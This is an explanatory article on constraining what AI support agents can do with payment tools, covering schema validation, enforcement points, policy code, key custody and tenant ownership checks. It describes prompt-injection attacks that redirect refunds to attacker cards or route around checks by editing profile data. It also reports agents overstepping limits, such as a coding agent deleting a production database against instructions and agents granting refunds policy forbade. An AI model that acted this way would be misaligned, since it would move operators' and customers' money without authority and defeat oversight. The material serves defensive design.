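# Limiting what an AI agent can do with a payment tool: rules on fields, amounts, customers and tenants

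## What an agent decides when it calls a payment tool

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use these agents in customer support, where some actions move money, such as refunding an order, issuing a credit or paying a claim. For these actions, the model fills in the payment details, including the recipient, the amount and the account the money comes from. Limits on a payment tool are rules about these details, which ordinary code outside the model checks before any money moves.

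A hypothetical platform hosts many online shops and runs one support agent for all of them. Each shop is a tenant, meaning a customer organisation that shares the system with others. The platform must keep each tenant's data and money separate. The agent answers shoppers' messages and can call a function named issue_refund. A shopper who paid $180 for an order writes that the parcel never came and asks for a refund.

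### How a request becomes a payment

The application sends the model the conversation and a description of each function it may request. The model answers in prose or with a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular values. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The application's code reads the request, runs the function and returns the result, and the model then writes its reply or makes another call. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but the operator writes and runs a refund function. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop and advises developers to assume that a response contains several calls, so the model can request two refunds in one turn.

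For the missing parcel, the model might emit this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "tenant_id": "shop_417",
    "customer_id": "cust_2093",
    "order_id": "ord_88150",
    "amount": 18000,
    "currency": "USD",
    "destination": "card_7731",
    "reason": "parcel not delivered"
  }
}
```

The names on the left are parameters, the tool's named inputs. The values on the right are arguments, and the model wrote all seven. The amount is in cents. No money has moved yet, and the platform's code can still reject the call.

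Few of the seven values need a language model's judgement. The platform knows the shop and the customer from the shopper's login. Such facts are trusted context, meaning they come from login and the operator's records, never from the model. The platform should use them to set tenant_id and customer_id, because a wrong value in either takes money from the wrong shop or credits the wrong person. The order record likewise supplies the currency and the destination, which is the card the shopper paid with.

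The model needs to choose the order number only if the shopper hasn't already done so. A shopper with three open orders may send a loosely worded message that could refer to any of them, and the model can reasonably work out which one is meant, provided that it can only choose among that shopper's orders. If the shopper has already picked the order from a menu, code can supply the number, so the model cannot get it wrong. OpenAI gives almost this example in its advice to developers, which is to drop the order_id parameter, give the model a submit_refund function with no inputs, and let code supply the order.

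The payment record caps the refund amount at $180, the shop's policy determines how much of that the shop refunds for a lost or damaged parcel, and the model may propose a figure within those limits. The model also writes the reason for the refund. This helps whoever reads the log later, but code should not accept it as grounds for paying, since the model can write any reason.

At least one toolkit leaves more to the model than this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that the public code of Stripe's Agent Toolkit forwards the model's own values for amount, currency and customer. The invented platform also keeps all seven parameters, so its code has to check each one.

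### What a schema can and cannot check

Developers describe a tool's inputs in a schema, which formally specifies the fields a call must have and their types. The schema for issue_refund might require that the amount be an integer, that the currency come from a list of three codes, that every field be present and that no others appear. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the schema. Without it, conformity is "best effort", and one of OpenAI's two main interfaces leaves strict mode off unless the developer turns it on. An application that moves money should therefore also validate the arguments itself.

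This kind of validation rejects an amount of "full refund", a missing order number or an invented eighth field. It accepts a refund of 180000 cents ($1,800) when the correct amount is 18000 ($180). It also accepts another customer's order number and a stranger's card if they have the right format. A schema can hold constants, and JSON Schema has a keyword for a maximum, though not every provider supports every keyword. But whether the shop owes this customer $180 depends on the order, earlier refunds and the policy, none of which are in the schema. Mellafe Zuvic gives the example of a payout account named acct_ATTACKER_999, which is as well-typed as the merchant's real one.

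A tool allow-list, the list of functions an agent may call, does not solve the problem either, because it includes issue_refund. The platform needs parameter constraints, which are rules, enforced in code, on the argument values a call may contain.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers met this problem long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to misuse its own authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler wrote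 debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's, and no way to state which one it was using for a given write. He considered having the compiler check for the billing file's name, but rejected the idea because other files were sensitive too and the list would grow. He preferred what he called a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users can then give the compiler access only to files they already have the right to write to.

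The support agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It uses the platform's payment credential, which can refund any order in any shop, but it takes requests from shoppers who can't. If the model copies a card number from a message into a tool call, the payment processor receives a valid credential and pays. OpenAI's submit_refund function, which takes no inputs, comes close to Hardy's remedy because the code supplies an order the session already has a right to, and nothing in the shopper's message can substitute another.

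Confusion is harder to prevent in a language model than it was in the compiler. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls such models "inherently confusable". A database engine treats instructions and data differently, and developers can enforce the separation, but a model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. He therefore doubts that anyone will ever remove the weakness entirely. He advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and to assume a worst case in which the attacker has direct access to the tool. With an unconstrained issue_refund, that attacker could send any sum to any card at any shop's expense.

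David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a support agent dealing with a shopper should be able to refund only what the shopper could have obtained from a self-service returns page.

### Honest mistakes and misleading text

An agent can make a bad payment call without being attacked. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 26 simulated airline-support tasks, five times each, with no adversarial attacks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The newest models broke the rules much less often overall, and severe violations were rare. Another language model judged the results, so the ranking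 of failure types is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) reproduces an episode from τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, in which an airline agent cancelled a booking and told the customer that a full refund was due because the booking was less than 24 hours old. The booking was older than that, and no other ground for cancellation applied. Code with access to the booking date could have refused the call. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an agent that offered a customer a $100 travel certificate as a goodwill gesture, which the airline's policy did not provide for. The conversation ended before the agent issued anything, and the run received full marks. A constraint on the tool's arguments would have blocked the certificate if the agent had tried to issue it, but would not have prevented the offer.

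The other cause of a bad call is text that misleads the model. In a prompt injection, the model follows text in material the agent reads as if it were an instruction. In the shop, an attached document might state that refunds for this order now go to a new card. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. One 2025 attack on ChatGPT, written as a routine work email about staff records, assured the assistant that it had full authorization. It worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. Filters for malicious text usually miss attacks like this because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. The shopper can also lie in the chat, for instance by claiming that an earlier refund never arrived.

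Some models fall for such stories far more often than others. In Mellafe Zuvic's test of 27 models, injected text presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. In a separate comparison, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28% with a crude injection to 100% with the plausible one. These are attempts in one author's sandbox, with no real money involved, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers succeed against deployed systems. Still, an operator who switches to a cheaper model to save money at high volume may be taking on considerably more risk.

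An extra zero and a planted card number both reach the payment code as argument values, so the code can compare them with the order record without identifying their cause.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

The platform can write "never refund more than $200" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It can also add a line of code that refuses any refund over 20,000 cents. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls the prompt version "Pretty Please" enforcement because it amounts to asking the model to comply. She cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Models make random errors, follow system prompts imperfectly, sometimes break rules to complete a task, and are vulnerable to injection. She accepts such text as guidance but objects to treating it as a control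 where code could enforce the rule.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, compared putting a rule in an agent's prompt with enforcing it in code. They prompted an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini not to leak data, then gave it a document with a planted instruction to leak some. It leaked data in all five trials. When code checked each email before sending, it leaked data in none, and legitimate emails still went out. Five trials on a small, older model are too few to show how often agents leak data. The same group's test on τ²-bench is closer to the refund case. Three frontier models had the written service policy in their prompts in every run, and code also enforced it in half of the runs. With enforcement, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. So the models did not reliably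 follow the policy in their prompts, and blocking their calls did not reduce task success on average. A likely reason is that a blocked agent receives an explanation and can try again.

The case for enforcing the limit in code holds even if models rarely break it. Suppose that a model obeys the sentence limiting refunds to $200 in 999 refunds out of 1,000, an invented figure. At 1,000 refunds a day, the platform should expect one violation a day, which could be for $210 or $21,000. A better model would make violations rarer but wouldn't reduce the largest possible loss. An attacker can also keep trying until one attempt works. A comparison in code gives the same answer every time, so no single refund exceeds $200, whatever led the model to request it.

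The bound depends on every call passing through the check, and on the rule itself. Palumbo and colleagues state that a policy which permits an unsafe action will let it happen. For example, a $200 cap allows a $150 refund to someone whose parcel did arrive. The platform therefore uses several rules together. The table lists them all and their effects on the $180 request, assuming the shopper has had no earlier refund on the order and the agent has paid out nothing else that day.

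| What the rule governs | Condition | The $180 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | The shop is the one in the logged-in session | Passes |
| Customer and order | The customer is the one logged in, and the order is theirs | Passes |
| Destination and currency | Both match the original payment | Passes |
| Order balance | All refunds on the order total no more than the customer paid | Passes, leaving $0 |
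| Single refund | At most $200 | Passes |
| Human approval | A person approves anything above $100 | Waits for approval |
| Customer's daily total | At most $300 | Passes, leaving $120 |
| Agent's daily total | At most $5,000 | Passes, leaving $4,820 |

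## Where to put the check and how to make it hold

The rules in the table limit the agent only if some component applies them before each payment. Security engineers call this component the enforcement point. It performs per-call authorization, which means deciding whether this caller may make this call with these values. The platform has to write this check, choose where it runs, and block any way to make a payment without it, because the enforcement point protects the money only if every call has to pass through it.

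### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents on a framework, a library that runs the loop between the model and its tools, and they might expect it to check the arguments. In an audit published in June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic looked for such a check in the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The check had to be fixed code that runs after the model requests a call and before the call takes effect, compares the argument values with a policy, and refuses by default. The audit lists the exact version of each codebase so others can repeat it.

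None of the frameworks makes this check by default. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model gave, usually check the structure of the input, and run the tool. LlamaIndex works in much the same way, and if the model names a tool that doesn't exist, it returns an error message to the model but raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit lets the developer choose which actions to expose, and the developer's key limits them further. Within those limits, it forwards the model's values, including the payment ID. An agent built on any of these defaults would pass a mistaken $1,800 refund straight to the payment code.

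LangChain lets developers attach their own code to a tool call, but whether that code can stop the call depends on where they attach it. A callback is a function that LangChain runs when something happens, such as a tool starting. LangChain ignores what the callback returns, so a callback that checks the $200 rule can log a refund that is too large but can't block it by returning "no". Middleware, which is code wrapped around the call, can block it. The *LangChain security guide* from Arcjet, a company that sells such middleware, still described callbacks this way in September 2026.

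The audit covers defaults in public code, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products. They all leave authorization to the developer, who may well have added it. The audit didn't cover the server that Stripe runs for agents, which has its own controls.

### A procedure that refuses by default

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, an open-source check that sits between the model and the tools. It takes the proposed call, some facts about the session from the application, and the operator's policy. No language model takes part in the decision. Simplified and put into Python, the published procedure is:

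```python
def decide(call, session, policy):
    try:
        rule = policy.tools.get(call.name)
        if rule is None:
            return deny("scope")

        for name, allowed in rule.allowed_values.items():
            if call.args[name] not in allowed:
                return deny("authorization")

        if rule.moves_money:
            amount = call.args[rule.amount_field]
            if not (is_finite_number(amount)
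                    and 0 <= amount <= rule.ceiling):
                return deny("money")

        if rule.needs_idempotency_key and not session.idempotency_key:
            return deny("idempotency")

        return allow()
    except Exception:
        return deny("error")
```

The procedure first refuses any tool name the policy doesn't list, including misspellings of real ones. It then compares each restricted argument with the values the operator allows. This step, which the audited frameworks lack, stops a well-formed call that contains a stranger's card. For tools that move money, the procedure also requires the amount to be a real number between zero and the ceiling.

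Tools that change something can also require an idempotency key, an identifier that marks a repeated request as the same payment. The application supplies this key, because if the model wrote it, a retry could carry a new key and pay the customer twice. ScopeGate checks only that a key is present, so the payment code still has to use it to recognise the repeat.

Suppose that the platform's policy lists only issue_refund, allows only the card on the order as a destination, and sets the ceiling at $200. The procedure would then decide as follows:

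| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Refund of $180 to the card on the order, with a key | Allow |
| A payout tool that the policy doesn't list | Deny: scope |
| Refund of $180 to another card | Deny: authorization |
| Refund of $1,800 to the card on the order | Deny: money |
| Refund of $180 to the card on the order, without a key | Deny: idempotency |
| Refund of $180 with no destination at all | Deny: error |

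The missing destination makes the lookup crash, and the last two lines of the code turn the crash into a refusal. This is called failing closed, which means denying the call when a rule is missing, an input is malformed or the check itself breaks. Failing closed also blocks legitimate refunds while the check is broken. At 1,000 refunds a day, an hour's outage delays about 42 of them, and the platform can issue those later. If the platform let calls through during the outage instead, no caps would apply, and an attacker who could crash the check could remove the caps at will.

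Code can also fail open without crashing. An early ScopeGate prototype accepted an amount that wasn't a number because its comparison with the ceiling didn't reject such values. The current version requires proof that the amount is in range.

The procedure has gaps that an operator needs to fill. It refuses unlisted tools but checks only the parameters that the operator restricted, so if the operator forgets to restrict the destination, any destination passes. Its sets of allowed values suit a merchant with one payout account, but the right card for a refund depends on the order, so the platform has to look it up for each call. The procedure also checks each call separately. A hundred $200 refunds would pass, and the platform needs to limit the daily total to stop them.

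### How much the tests show

Mellafe Zuvic first showed that the missing check matters in running code, using real LangChain tools connected to a mocked merchant account and a fixed output in place of a compromised model. The output was a call to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain executed it. With ScopeGate in front, the same call failed at the authorization step. In a companion test without ScopeGate, LlamaIndex also executed the call.

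That refusal follows almost directly from the design, because the attacker's account wasn't in the allowed set. The larger tests are more useful as a search for programming errors. One used a fixed collection of 48 unauthorized calls with altered names, wrong types, odd amounts or missing keys, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. The same collection had exposed the prototype's error with amounts. In the other test, a language model played the attacker for 40 rounds and saw ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized calls, which all failed, nine malformed calls, and two legitimate calls, which went through.

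A check that refused everything would also have stopped those attacks, so the rate of wrong refusals matters as much. ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls, five from each of two models. The ten calls weren't a random sample of real requests, and even if they had been, the true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. One author wrote the check, the tests and the policy, and all the payments were mocked. The evidence supports the claim that the code does what its policy specifies on the inputs tried, but it doesn't show how often the code would wrongly refuse requests at a real support desk.

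In Mellafe Zuvic's 27-model test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted the unauthorized call, while GPT-4o mini attempted it in every trial. A check is therefore useful even when the current model has a clean record, because that record is no protection once the operator replaces the model.

### In the application or beside it

Mellafe Zuvic describes three places where the same function can run: as middleware in the application, in a proxy beside it, or in a central gateway. The tests used the middleware version. The function gives the same answer in all three places, but they differ in which facts are available and how easily a call can bypass the check.

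Middleware has access to the most information because it runs in the application, alongside the customer's session and the order database. For example, one query can show that the customer paid $180 and has received no refund. Several frameworks offer a hook for middleware, including Google's Genkit, which added one in May 2026. *Announcing Genkit Middleware* (Gill, 2026) recommends the hook for uses such as human approval before a destructive call.

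Middleware covers only the calls it wraps. If a developer later adds a second agent, or a nightly job that calls the refund function directly, those calls skip the check. Arcjet's *LangChain agent guard* documents separate wrappers for tools that the developer's code calls and for agents in which the model picks the tool, so a team that does both needs both wrappers. Putting the check inside the refund function closes most of these gaps, because every caller in the application then runs it. An agent that can execute code or edit files where the application runs could still change the check or call the payment company itself.

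In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, accepts that checks in agent or tool code are more robust than prompts. But it argues that they become hard to audit when a company scatters them across many tools. This matters less for a platform with one refund function than for one with forty tools and six teams.

A proxy, or sidecar, is a small separate program on the same machine. The application sends it each tool call, and the proxy checks the call and contacts the payment company. It can use only the facts the application sends and the records the operator lets it read. The application should therefore send the shopper's signed login token, which the proxy can verify, rather than a customer number that the model could have written.

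A proxy takes extra work, but it can hold the payment key in a process that the agent can't read. If the application keeps a copy of the key for some older feature, the agent's calls could still go straight to the payment company, and the proxy would have no record of them. To prevent this, the operator can remove the copy and set a network rule that lets only the proxy connect to the payment company.

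### A central gateway: Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

A gateway is a shared service through which all of a company's agents reach their tools. AWS sells one as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Customers can attach rules to the gateway, written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for authorization. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between decisions, so the same request always gets the same decision.

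According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway builds each request from the caller's identity, which it takes from a signed login token, and the tool name and arguments in the model's call. Cedar then evaluates all the rules that apply. It allows the call if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, and otherwise denies it, so the order of the rules makes no difference.

The invented platform could write these two rules, with GATEWAY_ARN standing for the gateway's identifier:

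```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"GATEWAY_ARN"
)
when {
  context.input.currency == "USD" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 20000
};

forbid(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"GATEWAY_ARN"
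)
when {
  principal.hasTag("tenant_id") &&
  principal.getTag("tenant_id") == "shop_902"
};
```

The permit rule allows dollar refunds up to $200. The forbid rule suspends refunds for shop_902, perhaps during a fraud investigation. A $180 refund for shop_417 matches only the permit rule, so Cedar allows it. The same refund for shop_902 matches both rules, and Cedar denies it. A $250 refund for shop_417 matches neither rule, and Cedar denies it too.

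If the login token of a shop_902 shopper lacks the tenant_id field, the forbid rule doesn't match but the permit rule still does, so the refund goes through. The platform can prevent this by making the permit rule require the field too, so that a request without it is denied.

A broad permit rule weakens the default in a similar way. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* describes a design where one rule permits every tool on the gateway and another forbids one of them for some users. This is convenient where most tools are harmless, but on a gateway with a refund tool, any tool a developer adds later is open to every logged-in user until someone forbids it. The gateway also has a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them. This mode is useful for testing rules on real traffic, but if an operator forgets to switch it off, the gateway won't block any calls that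 break the rules.

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a Cedar rule can use the caller's identity, including fields from the login token, and the arguments of the call. It can't look up the order, so it can check a $180 refund against a fixed $200 limit, but not against what this customer paid or has already been refunded. The refund service behind the gateway has to make those comparisons.

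A rule's reliability also depends on where its facts come from. A sample rule in AWS's explanation of why it chose Cedar forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. But the order date is an argument supplied by the model, not trusted context. If the model enters last week's date for a purchase made a year ago, the rule allows the refund. The rule would be sound if the refund service read the date from the order record.

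In August 2026 AWS added rules to the gateway that take earlier calls into account. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists uses such as capping the total sum at risk in one session and requiring steps in a set order. AWS built the rules on Dogwood, a new open-source language. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* reports that AWS added limits on the rate of calls at the same time.

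A central gateway makes an emergency easier to handle. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an unconditional forbid rule that stops every tool call on the gateway, and another that disables only the refund tool. The gateway also omits any tool that the rules would always deny from the agent's tool list. In addition to the gateway's checks, *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, part of AWS's security guidance, recommends schemas at the model and validation in the tool's code, and assigns conditions that depend on outside records to the tool's code.

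These rules don't apply to a call that bypasses the gateway. If the refund service also accepts requests from inside the company's network, an agent on that network can call it directly. The refund service should accept refund requests only from the gateway, and the gateway or the service should hold the payment key.

### Who holds the payment key

Whoever holds the key to the payment account can make payments without going through any enforcement point. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that a person, agent or system with an account's full secret key can do anything in it, including issuing refunds and triggering payouts. An agent with that key and a tool for sending web requests can therefore issue refunds without a refund tool.

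Keeping the key out of the prompt is easy. The published examples for Stripe's Agent Toolkit pass it in the application's configuration, so the model never needs to read it. But the application's process still has the key, and an agent that can run commands may be able to read it from a configuration file or an environment variable (a setting that programs on the machine can look up). Stripe's *API keys* recommends a secrets vault, which stores keys and releases them only to approved programs. For the platform, the only approved program should be the enforcement point or the refund service behind it.

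Stripe also lets the account's owner restrict a key to particular IP addresses. If someone copies the key and uses it from elsewhere, Stripe blocks the request and notifies the owner. This works well for a gateway on its own server but less well for a proxy on the agent's machine, because the agent and the proxy normally reach Stripe from the same address.

The agent still needs a credential to reach the gateway or the refund service, and the operator should give that credential as few permissions as the task allows. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design in which the agent acts with the permissions of the employee using it. A salesperson's request reaches the customer database with the salesperson's department attached, and the database returns only the records that department may read. AWS demonstrated this with reading data,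 not payments, but the same design can be applied to refunds. The refund service keeps the key that can refund any order in any shop. If it requires the shopper's own login token with every request, a hijacked agent can ask for refunds only on that shopper's orders.

In December 2026, AWS announced a product that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity and credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). With separate identities, a refund service could accept a company's support agent but reject its marketing agent.

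### Limits at the payment provider

Every call to the platform's Stripe account reaches Stripe, so limits set there apply even when a call bypasses the middleware, proxy or gateway. These limits are coarser because Stripe has its own record of the payment but not the shop's returns policy, the conversation or the shopper's session.

The basic limit is a restricted key. For each type of resource, the owner sets the key's permission to none, read or write. The refund service's key might have write permission for refunds, read permission for charges and nothing else, so nobody can use it to trigger a payout. The permission doesn't limit amounts, so a key that can create an $18 refund can also create one for $18,000.

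Approval rules add conditions on the amount. In Stripe, an administrator can make a refund wait for a second person's approval, or block it, depending on its size, who requested it, or how many requests arrived in a given period (*Set up two-party approvals*). Stripe permits only one active rule for each kind of action, so the invented platform could have Stripe hold refunds above $100 for approval but would have to enforce the $200 block in its own code. Checkout.com, another payment company, offers a similar approval step for refunds above a chosen amount (*Configure account rules*).

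If the account's owner tags a restricted key as belonging to an agent, Stripe by default requires approval for actions such as refunds and payouts. When the agent requests a refund, Stripe returns an error and opens an approval request, which expires after 14 days if nobody approves it. The administrator can loosen or delete the default rules. A rule that applies only to agent-tagged keys doesn't cover refunds made with an ordinary key, which is another reason to keep ordinary keys away from the agent.

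Stripe runs a server for agents that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The June audit did not examine this server's controls. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, in a version from November 2026, marks creating a refund as an action that needs human confirmation when the agent acts on a user's behalf. Stripe also announced that from December the server would reject full secret keys and any restricted key without the agent tag. These controls reduce the danger for anyone who uses the server, but they don't add a check on argument values to the toolkit's public code. The audit's finding about that code therefore stands unless Stripe has changed it separately.

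A tool's name may not show what a call does. On Stripe's server, an agent creates a refund through a general tool called stripe_api_write, which also updates customers, cancels subscriptions and changes prices. A tool allow-list in the agent's application can only permit or forbid all of these actions together. Stripe notes that whether it asks for confirmation depends on the action and not only on the tool's name. A platform that puts its own check in front of this server has to read the call's arguments to tell whether it is a refund.

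A platform can also limit an agent that buys things by giving it a payment card with a maximum. *Agents Open the Wallet*, an early report on Stripe's toolkit, describes single-use virtual debit cards. If the platform gave a purchasing agent a single-use card with a $200 limit, the card's issuer would decline any larger charge, regardless of what had happened in the agent's software. A card limit would not restrain issue_refund, because refunds draw on the merchant's balance rather than a card.

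### Who can change the rules

An agent that can edit the rules can remove its own limits. Few operators would give an agent a tool for changing the refund limit, but they might let it change what the check permits in less obvious ways. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed throughout a conversation.

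An agent can also get around a check by changing the data it relies on, which is easier to miss than a change to the rule itself. Suppose the platform allows refunds to any card saved in the customer's profile, and the support agent also has a tool for updating profiles. A planted message could lead the agent to save a new card and then refund to it. The check would allow the refund because the card is in the profile. The platform can prevent this by comparing the destination with the card that paid for the order, using a payment record that the agent can't write to.

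People with access to the rules can also make mistakes or act dishonestly. Stripe lets an account require a second person's approval before anyone creates, changes or deletes an approval rule. A platform that keeps its rules in code can do the same by requiring a colleague to review each change. It should also not let the agent's account write to that code.

Some products conflict with Mellafe Zuvic's requirement, which explicitly covers writing the policy before the agent runs. AgentCore lets an administrator describe a rule in English and has a language model translate it into Cedar. AWS then analyses the result mathematically and can detect a rule that allows everything, one that can never apply, or two that conflict. This is a reasonable compromise if a person reads the rule before it takes effect, since no shopper's message reaches the model that writes it. The analysis can't show whether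 the model wrote the limit the administrator meant. For example, in a system that counts in cents, a rule that caps refunds at 200,000 is valid Cedar and permits refunds of up to $2,000, even if the administrator meant a lower limit.

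## Tying the call to the right tenant, customer and payee

A refund within every cap can still take money from the wrong shop or send it to the wrong person. To prevent this, the platform has to determine whose money a call spends, whose order it refunds and which card receives the money. The platform can usually get these details from the shopper's login and the payment record, and its code has to make sure each call matches them.

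### Three ways to set the tenant and the customer

The invented platform lets the model write tenant_id and customer_id, so the simplest safeguard compares both with the session:

```python
if (call.tenant_id != session.tenant_id
        or call.customer_id != session.customer_id):
    return deny("identity")
```

This refuses every call that names another shop or another customer. If a call names shop_902 in a shop_417 conversation, the model has either made a mistake or followed planted text, and the platform can alert someone. However, the model has to copy two identifiers exactly, and an error in either blocks a refund that the shop owes.

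The platform can avoid those slips by removing both parameters from the tool, so that the model fills in five values and code adds the shop and the customer from the session. The model may still include a tenant_id copied from the conversation, and the code must not use it. In Python, for example, `{**session_ids, **call.args}` merges two sets of values and keeps the later value when both contain the same field, so the model's tenant_id would replace the session's. Rejecting any call that contains an unlisted field prevents this.

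Even when code compares the values or fills them in, the application may hold a payment credential that works for every shop. A bug in that code, or a new feature that skips it, can then charge the wrong shop. A credential that works for only one tenant limits the damage. When a shop_417 conversation begins, a separate service issues a credential for shop_417. The refund service compares the credential's shop with the shop recorded on the order and rejects the refund if they differ.

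Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) describe a credential of this general kind in *AGENTCAP*. Their system issues a signed token for each approved call, and a separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. The token specifies the agent, the session, the action and the resource, such as a bank account's transfers. In their banking example, it lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. They did not design it for tenants, but a platform could define the resource as "refunds at shop_417". The service that issues the tokens would still have to choose the right shop.

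| Error | Compare with session | Fill in from session | One-tenant credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names another shop | Refused | Cannot happen | Refused |
| The model names another customer of the same shop | Refused | Cannot happen | Goes through |
| The model picks another shop's order | Goes through | Goes through | Refused |
| The model picks another customer's order in the same shop | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |

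The platform should fill in both values and also use a one-tenant credential, because each measure stops errors the other doesn't. Even together, they allow a refund on another customer's order in the same shop, so code must also check the order itself.

### Why a matching tenant is not enough

A shopper logged in to shop_417 as cust_2093 mistypes an order number. The number they enter, ord_90266, belongs to an order at shop_902, where somebody else paid $180 with card_3305. The agent looks up the order, finds the price and the card, and requests a refund with the correct tenant_id and customer_id. If the platform had no one-tenant credential, its checks would give these results:

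| Check | What code compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | shop_417 with the session | Passes |
| Customer | cust_2093 with the session | Passes |
| Destination | card_3305 with the card that paid for ord_90266 | Passes |
| Order balance | $180 with the $180 paid for ord_90266 | Passes |
| Single refund | $180 with the $200 cap | Passes |
| Ownership | The shop and customer on ord_90266 with the session | Fails |

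Without the ownership check, the person asked to approve the call would see a refund of an ordinary amount to the card that paid. If they approved it, shop_902 would lose $180 to a customer who hadn't asked for a refund. The destination and balance checks passed because they compared the call with the wrong order. Code should therefore check ownership first, then run the other checks on the verified order.

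Web developers call this fault broken object-level authorization. The caller is allowed to use the function, but changes an identifier in the request to reach somebody else's record. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists it first (API1:2023) among the security risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to one another. In one of OWASP's examples, a platform that hosts online shops puts the shop's name in the address of its revenue data. In a similar example from *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, an attacker replaces shop1 with shop2 in a request for financial information, and the server returns the information without checking permissions.

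OWASP warns that comparing the session's user ID with an ID in the request solves only a small subset of these cases. In the refund example, that comparison would check customer_id and miss the error in order_id. OWASP also distinguishes this fault from one where callers can use a function they should not have access to at all. An agent therefore needs an ownership check on records as well as a tool allow-list, which only limits the functions it can call.

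The check can be a single database query:

```python
order = db.fetch_one(
    """SELECT * FROM orders
       WHERE order_id = %s
         AND tenant_id = %s
         AND customer_id = %s""",
    (call.order_id, session.tenant_id, session.customer_id),
)
if order is None:
    return deny("order")
```

The query needs both the shop and the customer. If it left out the customer, any shop_417 customer could request refunds on other customers' orders there. If it left out the shop, someone who buys from both shop_417 and shop_902 through one platform account could have a shop_902 order refunded in a shop_417 session, under the wrong returns policy. The refusal should be the same whether the order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist, so that nobody can use the agent to find out which order numbers are real.

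Long random order numbers are harder to guess, but they don't replace the query, because the model can get a valid number from an attachment or an earlier tool result.

Leaving tenant_id out of the tools can give a false sense of safety. *Multi-Tenant Policies*, an example in the documentation of the open-source library ai-tool-guard, takes the tenant from the incoming request, and its tools have no tenant_id. But its access rules check only the tenant's subscription plan and the user's role. One tool fetches a record by collection and ID, and no rule checks that the record belongs to the tenant. The fetching code is a placeholder, so developers who adapt the example have to add that check themselves. The example also assigns the tenant name "unknown" to a request with no tenant header and still lets it use the read tools, although the documentation tells developers to take tenant details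 from a verified login in production. A payment system should refuse a request without a tenant.

An agent connector has exposed data across tenants. On May 1, 2025, Asana, a maker of work-management software, released a server that let customers reach their Asana data from AI applications through the Model Context Protocol. On June 4 the company found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to server users in other organisations. According to UpGuard (2025), the exposure was limited to the projects, tasks and other objects that a user's permissions covered, and nothing indicates that anyone exploited the bug or viewed another organisation's data. Asana notified customers on June 16. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) describes the server as opt-in and reports that Asana disabled it from June 5 to June 17.

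The Asana case shows that a fault in a connector's own code can put tenants' data at risk without an attacker or a mistake by a model. UpGuard's account gives no technical cause, so it doesn't show whether Asana lacked an ownership check. The bug appears to have been present since the first release and to have gone unnoticed for almost five weeks. A platform can look for such faults by logging in as a test user of one shop and requesting another shop's orders through every tool.

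### When the session does not settle the tenant

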